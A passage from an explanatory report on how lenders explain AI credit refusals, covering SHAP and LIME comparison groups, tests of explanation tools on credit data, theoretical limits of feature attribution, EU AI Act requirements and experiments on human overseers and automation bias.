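Suppose the bank instead compares her with its financially strongest customers, who on average have an income of 70 thousand, 5 years at their address and 0.1 missed payments. The third group in the table contains applicants who only just passed.

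| Comparison group | Baseline | Income | Years at address | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (40, 6, 0.25) | 420 | −20 | −40 | −60 |
| Strongest customers (70, 5, 0.1) | 482 | −80 | −30 | −72 |
| Just passed (45, 2, 0.5) | 370 | −30 | 0 | −40 |

The model, the applicant and the score of 300 are the same in every row, but a notice that gives only one reason would cite her missed payment in the first row and her income in the second. All the numbers are correct, but they depend on whether she is compared with the average applicant or with the bank's best customers, and the notice doesn't state which comparison the bank used.

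With three inputs, the bank could list all of them and avoid the problem. With hundreds, it has to leave most of them off, so the choice of comparison group determines which factors an applicant hears about. Suppose this bank lists two reasons. The second is length of residence if the bank compares the applicant with all applicants, but income if it compares the applicant with those who narrowly passed, in which case length of residence isn't listed. The official comments accept both groups, so a bank that would rather not draw attention to how it treats people who have moved can use the group that narrowly passed and stay within the rules.

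Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing a refused applicant with a group near the approval line. The notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused her rather than approved her, and to show her where she fell short of qualifying. They apply this argument to a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons with Shapley values. The procedure allows a comparison near the line, but the bank's illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

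Their argument is convincing. The strongest customers have 122 points more than approval requires, and part of the applicant's −80 for income measures how rich those customers are, which doesn't explain why she was refused. But lenders wouldn't have to follow the argument unless the official comments changed, because they explicitly allow lenders to compare her with all applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues also show that Shapley values can hide a reason when inputs interact. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise a risk score by 4, but only if both occur. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other inputs. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so each gets 2, and a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use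 would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item on the notice. If the figure for credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Lenders could instead rank inputs by how much the score improves when each one alone is corrected, but this fails in the opposite case. If a penalty applies when either of two inputs is wrong, and both are, correcting only one does not improve the score, so neither would make the list. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that lenders have to justify their ranking by the purpose of the notice, and leave open which ranking is best.

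LIME, the other well-known attribution method, dates from 2016. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each copy and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to her real data. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For the loan score, they would match the formula's own weights of 2 for each thousand of income, 10 for each year and −80 for each missed payment. These weights don't rank her reasons, because a thousand of income and a missed payment are not comparable units. To rank them, the bank would have to decide how much income she lacks, which again requires somebody to compare her with.

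### Testing the tools on real credit data

Even with a sensible comparison group, a lender needs to know whether its tool picks out inputs that matter to the model. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, arranged tests of tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools on the same lending models. Two Stanford professors led the empirical work, which *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes. Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures paid for the project.

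The researchers used a large credit bureau's records of a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017. They built four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network with few inputs, an XGBoost model and a large neural network with hundreds of inputs. Four of the companies contributed their own models. The open-source tools included SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the applicants and measures how much worse the predictions get.

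Nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's refusals, so the team could not mark the answers right or wrong. For notices to applicants, it used two indirect tests. In the first, it looked for people with values similar to a refused applicant's on the inputs a tool had named. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse these people too. In the second, it changed the named inputs to better values and compared the drop in predicted default risk with the effect of changing randomly chosen inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

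Some tools passed, because changing the inputs they named lowered the predicted risk more than changing correlated inputs or randomly chosen ones. Other tools did no better than correlated inputs or even a random choice. A lender using one of those would send its customers reasons that are little better than random, and neither the lender nor the customers could tell by reading them. The difference between good and bad tools was larger for complex models, where lenders need the tools most. But tools that did badly on complex models also did badly on simple ones, so a lender could rule out the worst tools by testing them on a model it understands.

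The good tools mostly agreed. Many of their remaining disagreements came from near-duplicate inputs. For example, a complex model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and one tool may pick the first while another picks the second. When the team combined such inputs into a broader category, most of the disagreement disappeared.

Combining inputs also affects which reasons the applicant receives. If three kinds of late payment contribute −20 each, all three rank behind an income contribution of −50. If the lender combines them as "late payments", they rank first at −60. A lender therefore has to choose its categories as carefully as its comparison group.

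The credit bureau had masked the names of many inputs, so the researchers couldn't test how well lenders carry out the last step, translating a model's inputs into the phrases on a notice. This is a large gap, because the 2023 circular was about that step, and a lender with an excellent tool can still get it wrong by choosing the closest listed reason. The study also didn't compare the tools with interpretable models, which don't need them, so it can't settle Rudin's claim that lenders should use such models in the first place.

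Blattner and Spiess concluded that no tool is best for every task and that lenders remain responsible for choosing and checking the ones they use. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* called the tools promising and suggested that guidance from regulators could encourage more consistent use. But the CFPB has since withdrawn the guidance it had. Banks may still face questions from another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which according to PYMNTS is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

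### Why a short list is enough under US law

According to the CFPB's 2022 circular, Congress required lenders to notify applicants of the reasons for a credit refusal in order to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct mistakes and improve their chances. A list of factors without weights can satisfy the law because Congress did not intend the notice to let people reconstruct the decision.

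The list helps applicants spot mistakes quite well. Someone who has never missed a payment will notice "payment history" if it is listed. The list is much less useful as advice. In the example, the applicant's second reason, when she is compared with all applicants, is length of residence. If she stays at her address until she reaches the average of 6 years, she will have 340 points and the bank will refuse her again. She would learn only from a counterfactual that she needs 8 years. She may not even know whether to raise or lower a factor, since "number of credit cards" could mean too many or too few. SHAP's minus sign shows that the factor hurt her, but the lender need not tell her what would have been better.

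A list like this would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice or Germany's Federal Court, which both expect a company to explain how it used the data. But an American applicant gets her reasons within weeks and, unlike the SCHUFA claimants, without suing anyone. The American notice is often more useful to someone who wants to find a wrong entry before applying again.

Colorado will soon require more than federal law does. From 1 January 2027, banks there must tell customers when AI contributes to a decision about them, show them all the data it used to refuse a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's implementing rules also cover those two activities. The loan applicant would then see the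 "1" beside missed payments even if the bank's choice of comparison group had kept payment history off the notice. With hundreds of inputs, though, she might have to search a long list to find it, and the advice to stop at four reasons is meant to prevent that kind of disclosure.

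## Tests of whether explanation methods describe the model

The Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a lender that explains refusals with SHAP or LIME needs to know whether those explanations accurately describe its model. Blattner and Spiess could test this only indirectly, because there is no known set of correct reasons for a complex model's refusals to compare the explanations with. A simpler check is to run several methods on the same prediction and see whether they agree.

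### Six methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One participant had two explanations of the same loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

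This can happen even with a model that anyone can read. For the loan score, the gradient is how much the score changes when an input increases by one unit. A method called gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the applicant's value for that input.

| Method | Income | Years at address | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 10 | −80 |
| Gradient × input | 60 | 20 | −80 |
| SHAP, compared with the average applicant | −20 | −40 | −60 |

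Gradient × input gives the applicant's income a positive score, while SHAP gives it a negative one. Both scores are correct, because only SHAP compares her with the average applicant. The methods measure different things, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that either is unfaithful to the model. But a customer who receives only a list of inputs can't tell what the bank's method measured.

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between two explanations by comparing their top inputs. They counted how many inputs appear in both lists, how many of those shared inputs have the same rank, and how many have the same sign. If we compare all three inputs under gradient × input and SHAP, the lists contain the same inputs, but only the missed payment has the same rank and sign in both.

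The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models for four datasets. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom the COMPAS program had scored. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so facts that one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom in the other. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

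On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both rated the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But two gradient methods that rated individual pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which one to rely on. They picked SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements in which it was an option, and gradient × input in 7 percent. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because people often want an explanation to find out whether a model does something unexpected. Of the 14 participants who had encountered conflicting explanations at work, only two mentioned measuring which explanation was more faithful.

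*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce confusion for data scientists, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

Disagreement between explanation methods matters more if the person who picks the explanation has something to gain. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial situations. A hospital and the company that builds its diagnostic software both want to find the software's mistakes. A bank that has refused a customer a loan expects her to use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to pick one she can't contest.

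The bank can choose from many counterfactuals. Using a common type of unreadable model and the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each person. The bank can also choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, or change the model itself. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of decision trees also worked for a logistic regression trained on the same data.

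In another test, a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94 percent of their predictions about diabetes patients. Their SHAP explanations could differ clearly even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. Two models can reach the same result for different reasons, so this doesn't show that SHAP was unfaithful. But a bank with two equally accurate models can determine which reasons its customers hear by choosing which model to use.

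In the strangest result, the researchers trained one classifier on breast cancer data to 96 percent accuracy and another of the same type on random labels, so that it learned nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. Again, both sets may be faithful to their models. But a patient or judge who finds an explanation convincing has learned very little about whether the model is any good.

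All of this can happen when the calculations are done honestly on ordinary models. A developer can also build a model so that these methods miss an input the model uses.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who is allowed to run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for an authority that suspects discrimination, which could submit thousands of invented applicants who differ only in how long they have lived at their address and compare the results. The refused applicant can't do that, but an explanation can still help her spot a wrong entry in her file, even if the bank chose that explanation from a hundred possible ones. The argument is therefore stronger against using explanations for supervision than against giving them to customers.

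### What SHAP values can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether people can infer from an attribution how a model's output would change if an input changed. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, and an examiner may want to know whether the score depends on income at all.

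The theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the contributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for the comparison group. Second, if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input must get the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

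The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The input can take any value in a range around the person's own, and some of the comparison group have values outside the immediate neighbourhood being studied.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the person and in a different, fairly simple way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

Under these assumptions, nobody can be sure of beating random guessing by looking at the attribution. If sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting one that is absent, then specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on SHAP values can guarantee a better combination for every such model.

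A model with income as its only input shows why. Suppose the applicant earns 30 thousand and scores 300, and everyone in the comparison group earns 60 thousand and scores 320. SHAP gives her income a contribution of −20. Between these incomes, the score might rise steadily, or it might dip to 280 at 35 thousand before recovering, in which case a small raise would lower her score. The contribution is −20 either way, because SHAP uses only the model's scores at 30 and 60 thousand. If the comparison group also scored 300, the contribution would be zero, even though income is the model's only input.

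The theorem covers the worst case, which may involve models nobody would train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages over simple curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They found settings in which the contribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, if n = 2, a person has x = 1, and the comparison group's values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, then the contribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. For any a between 0.5 and 2.5, raising x raises the output but the contribution is negative. About 30 percent of draws fall in this range.

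The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, five of tables and three of images. To get a known result to compare with the attributions, they took 20 examples per dataset, moved one input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the attribution predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

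This is strong evidence against using SHAP values as advice on small changes, but weaker evidence against using them for credit notices. The tests covered neural networks, while many lenders use decision trees. A notice is also supposed to explain why an applicant fell short, which is closer to what SHAP calculates. Some tools in the FinRegLab study did identify inputs whose improvement lowered the predicted risk. That is compatible with the test results, because a method that compares an applicant with very different people may describe large changes better than small ones.

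Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to run the model on many changed inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, then n runs detect a dependence on one input with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the input moves and ε is the smallest change in the output that matters. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92 percent chance of detection. The number of runs needed rises steeply if the question concerns several inputs changing together. For ten inputs, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90 percent. A bank can easily do that many runs for one disputed decision, but it first has to ask a precise question, such as whether 5,000 more in income would have been enough.

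### When an explanation rules nothing out

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless. "The model gave you 300 points because your score is 300" is true of every model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation adds anything to the prediction itself. Their test works as follows:

1. List every model the bank might be using, given what the applicant knows about it.
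2. Keep those that would give her the same score.
3. Of these, keep only those that would also give her the same explanation.
4. Check whether the remaining models could still treat any sample of other applicants in every way that was possible before step 3.

If they could, the explanation is uninformative. She can't conclude anything certain from it about how the model would treat someone else, or her after her circumstances change.

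| Explanation | Uninformative if she knows only that the model is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A smooth function, even one with limited slopes | The slope can't change abruptly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual | A continuous function or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer counterfactual exists |

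The theorems assume that any combination of input values can occur in the population, so they don't directly cover data in which some combinations are impossible. They also assume that the company computes its explanations exactly and honestly. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so providing more of them doesn't help.

The exception for counterfactuals is useful. If the bank can guarantee the applicant that 8 years at her address is the closest change that would get her the loan, she knows that it would refuse every applicant who differs from her by less than that. But most software searches for counterfactuals by trial and error and can't guarantee that it has found the closest one.

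SHAP can be uninformative even for a model that adds up separate points for each input, if the points can jump arbitrarily from one value to the next. An applicant might learn exactly what 2 years at her address contributed, but not what 3 years would contribute. SCHUFA's published points table supplies this information.

The standard is demanding because it counts only conclusions that are certain, whereas people usually act on likely ones, and a bank's model learned from real loans is probably less erratic than the theorems allow. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version for later work. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all, even if it is of little use. The result matters a great deal to someone who plans the next two years around the bank's advice, but less to someone looking for a wrong entry in her file,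 who doesn't have to predict anything.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit for inputs that carry nearly the same information. Its main assumption is that equally good models can differ in which of these inputs they rely on. Suppose a lender's data include both years at an address and years with the same electricity supplier. The model from one training run may rely on the address, and the model from the next on the supplier. A faithful ranking of the inputs by importance would have to change with the model, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves the order of the two inputs open. The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

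This supports combining near-duplicate inputs into one category, as FinRegLab's researchers did. A lender that reports "stability of residence" doesn't have to decide which of the two inputs came first.

### Top marks for SHAP

Despite these results, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks SHAP first. The paper scores ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three of these measure whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names only inputs that influence the output, leaves out only inputs that don't, and covers the model's full reasoning. SHAP got 5 for the first two and 3 for the third, while LIME got 2 for all three.

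The researchers then read the Act and decided which properties each provision requires. They gave mandatory properties a weight of 1, optional ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. For each group of properties, they divided the weighted average of the scores by 5, then averaged the group results to get the overall result. They also excluded methods of the wrong kind, such as those that describe only the whole model when Article 86 requires an explanation of one decision.

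Article 86, as they read it, requires the first two measures of faithfulness but not the third. It also makes stability mandatory and partly requires resistance to manipulation. Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a short rule, scored 1 and 3 on these. Its robustness is therefore (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 / 5 = 0.33. The same calculation gives these results for four of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
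|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, which produces counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also leads for Articles 13 and 14, the rules on instructions for deployers and on human oversight, with 0.84.

The weak point is how the three researchers produced the scores from 1 to 5. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers changed every one after reading the literature on each method. The draft may still have influenced them, and they didn't run the methods on any model. They stress that the scores only compare these ten methods with each other and don't prove compliance.

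Sovrano and colleagues tested whether their ranking was stable by changing the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order stayed the same. They didn't vary the scores, which matter more. If SHAP got 3 instead of 5 on the two faithfulness measures that count here, its overall result for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just below Anchors. A 3 seems easy to defend, because a 5 is supposed to rule out omissions like the one in the one-input example above, where SHAP gives income a contribution of zero although the model uses nothing else.

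The legal half of the work is more useful. It separates what a deployer needs from what an applicant needs. A company could keep that structure and replace the scores with tests on its own model.

### Two explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards to supply the information that their theorems show is missing from explanations. The bank or software provider examines how the model behaves for inputs similar to the person's and adds the result to the explanation in plain language.

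Their loan card comes from a decision tree that they trained on German credit data with amounts in Deutsche Mark. The applicant has no savings, and the bank advises her to open a savings account and put 100 DM into it. The card then adds three pieces of information:

- The advice holds as long as she has more than 100 DM in savings and doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
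- A change in her job or in the number of people she supports may lead to another refusal.
- Applicants under 26.5 years with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

The condition about the checking account shows why the card is useful. Someone opening a savings account might easily open a checking account on the same day and could lose the loan because of it, a risk that the counterfactual alone did not reveal.

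The limits are easy to calculate for a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of questions and gives everyone with the same answers the same result. The researchers found the counterfactual with DiCE and read off the answers that lead to its result. Any applicant with those answers gets the loan. A counterfactual with such a region around it passes the test for informativeness even if the model could be any continuous function.

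The heart disease card is for a doctor whose software classifies a patient as sick, with a score of 0.565, and explains the result with SHAP values. In one example, age contributes −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may misread this as showing that the model would rate the first patient as a higher risk if he were ten years older.

A patient's predicted risk can fall as he ages even if the SHAP value for his age rises, because the contributions of his other inputs may also change with his age. Suppose the contribution of age rises by 0.22 over ten years, but that of chest pain during exercise falls by 0.30. The predicted risk then drops by 0.08. Günther and colleagues found a patient for whom the model's prediction went down as they raised his age, although the SHAP values for age went up among similar patients. SHAP values reliably show what a change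 in one input would do only if the model adds up separate effects.

To make the card, the researchers take the 50 most similar patients and plot the SHAP value of age against age. They then vary each patient's age, keep everything else the same, and run the model. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes they find. The doctor can read the plot as showing how age affects the prediction if the lines are close together, but should ignore it if they are far apart.

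Both cards address the criticism that explanations are uninformative, or at least show when an explanation is. The limits on the loan card hold for every applicant who meets them, but the dotted lines are based on 50 patients, so another patient could fall outside them. Those 50 are a fairly mixed group of men, aged 29 to 62, with resting blood pressure from 112 to 160.

The loan card has a more basic problem. It explains a single decision tree, which a bank could simply show to the applicant. Exact limits are much harder to find for large neural networks or hundreds of combined trees, the models for which customers need them most. The heart disease card explains a model of 100 trees, but its limits are only approximate. It is still unknown whether applicants or doctors understand the cards correctly, since the paper leaves user studies to future work.

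The cards also do little to stop a bank from choosing a convenient explanation, because it can still choose which of more than 100 available counterfactuals to put on a card. But the card commits the bank to a definite claim, which an authority can test by running the model. If the model refuses even one applicant who meets all the stated conditions, the card is wrong. A list of factors such as "payment history, length of residence, income" is much harder to refute.

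Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply cards to deployers under Article 13, and that a bank could use them to write the explanation Article 86 requires. For a loan applicant, the bank would have to add at least how long it will keep the current model, which the published example omits. If the bank retrains the model before she has saved her 100 DM, the limits on her card may no longer apply.

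## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Even an accurate explanation, such as one of Günther's cards, helps only if its reader can use it. The law's requirements for explanations mainly concern two groups of readers. An employee who oversees the loan software should notice when its output is wrong, and a refused applicant should be able to find mistakes in her file and decide whether to contest the refusal.

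### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act, one of the postponed rules for high-risk systems, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able "to correctly interpret" the output, to understand the system's limits, and to disregard or reverse its recommendations. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's Social Ministry, traces research on this bias to aviation, where the first experiments took place in the early 1990s.

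Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. A bank employee can understand the bias and still confirm the software's refusals because the bank gives her only two minutes per file. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can add an on-screen warning but does not control the employee's workload.

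### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether giving people a model they can read helps them find its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model's formula and weights. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

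The formula was about as simple as the loan score. It added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms 700,000 dollars higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. The researchers invented such an apartment to see who would correct the model's price. People who could read the formula corrected it less than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

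On ordinary apartments, people followed the readable two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one. They would have done better to copy the model, because it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers suspected that people overlooked the odd apartment because the weights took up so much of their attention. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual combinations, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. In the third experiment, participants had to estimate every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A bank could cheaply adopt both measures by having its software flag unusual files and its employees write down their own view before they see the score.

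### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Many systems explain a single output instead of the whole model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) had people judge beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with about 100 participants per condition. An AI recommended an answer and showed its confidence. For some participants, it also highlighted the words that had influenced it most or, in the law test, gave a short argument written by a person.

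On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 percent right and the AI got 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89 percent. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the book reviews or the law test either. On the beer reviews and the law test, however, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, which the averages did not show.

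Bansal and colleagues then tried showing people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

These experiments are several years old and used AI systems much weaker than today's. Language models now write far more fluent explanations, which could make matters better or worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by giving 308 Americans hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers had ChatGPT write explanations for the right and wrong answers, and added links to real web pages to some of the explanations.

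| What came with the answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though people opened a source in only about a quarter of cases.

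The best row depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right half the time, people answer 52.6 percent of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5 percent with both sources and an explanation. If it is right nine times out of ten, they answer 69.2 percent correctly with sources alone and 74.2 percent with both. So an explanation that merely persuades people can raise their average accuracy, provided the AI is usually right. But Article 14 requires human oversight because the AI is sometimes wrong, and in those cases the explanation made people less accurate.

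Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People did better on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, so a detailed explanation can sometimes reveal a mistake. Readers can't count on this, because most wrong explanations had no contradiction and people often miss flaws that are there. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people saw flawed chains of reasoning, and their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer.

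### The average effect

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, pooled results from 74 studies and compared people and AI working together with whichever of them was better alone. On average, the combination did worse, and explanations did not change this.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, measured how much explanations improve performance beyond the AI's advice alone. With 7,706 participants, he found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations. If employees judged an average of 75 out of 100 loan files correctly, with a standard deviation of 10 files between employees, this would mean about one more correct file. People who had both advice and explanations did better than people without AI by 0.52 standard deviations, or about five files, so most of the benefit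 seems to come from the advice.

Even the one extra file is doubtful, because the effect of explanations was only 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. An effect of 0.05 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Haag also compared three formats.

| Format | Improvement over AI advice alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
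| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Feature attribution did best and is the only format with a clearly positive result, but the differences between the formats could be due to chance. Other evidence is inconsistent. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), rules and examples often made people rely more on the AI even when it was wrong. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment in which examples misled people more than rules or feature attributions did when the AI was confident but wrong. It also describes another study in which feature attributions tended to increase over-reliance. This evidence does not support prescribing one format for all overseers.

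Counterfactuals may also have been at a disadvantage because the experiments measured whether people classified cases correctly. An employee who knows that 8 years at an address would have been enough for a loan still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay it. That information is useful to the applicant, but Haag's measure doesn't include this benefit.

### Learning when the AI is wrong

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined Vaccaro's 74 studies and found that only 10 told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

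When people received explanations but no feedback on what really happened, the human-AI combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With feedback, the combination tended to do better than either (0.30), though that estimate rests on only 24 measurements and its margin of error includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what really happened.

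This is plausible but unproven, because none of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is a reason for caution. Its participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and they outperformed the AI, but they did just as well without explanations as with them.

A bank would also find it hard to provide such feedback. It must wait months or years to learn whether a customer repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It could instead train its employees on old loans with known outcomes, though these too would include only approved applicants.

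### Recruiters and bankers who could see the bias

An overseer may also notice a problem and go along with it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan twelve times, with real money at stake. The applicants were real people, and the researchers had already measured their performance in a task.

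One group decided without AI help, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen also used LIME to rate each characteristic, so a participant might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

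The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also biased them against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants often overrode the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers therefore interpreted the behavior as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and found that people overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. Warning them not to rely too much on the software would not solve this problem.

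Both AI groups saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations increased or reduced discrimination. It does show that discrimination can continue even when the explanation reveals it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that wants employees to disregard points for a protected characteristic should probably tell them so in writing or, better, remove that characteristic from the model.

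### Feeling informed and being able to act

Unlike the bank employee, a refused applicant doesn't have to judge a stranger's chances of repaying, and she knows her own payment history better than the employee does. The poor results for overseers therefore don't show that explanations are useless to applicants.

One result of the apartment experiments even supports her. Participants who saw the formula with two inputs were best at predicting the model's output. This did little to help them correct the model, but an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would get her the loan needs to be able to make such predictions. However, people who saw all eight weights predicted the output worse than people who saw none. An applicant who can spend an evening with a points table may do better than a participant making quick estimates, but a long list of weights clearly does not guarantee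 understanding.

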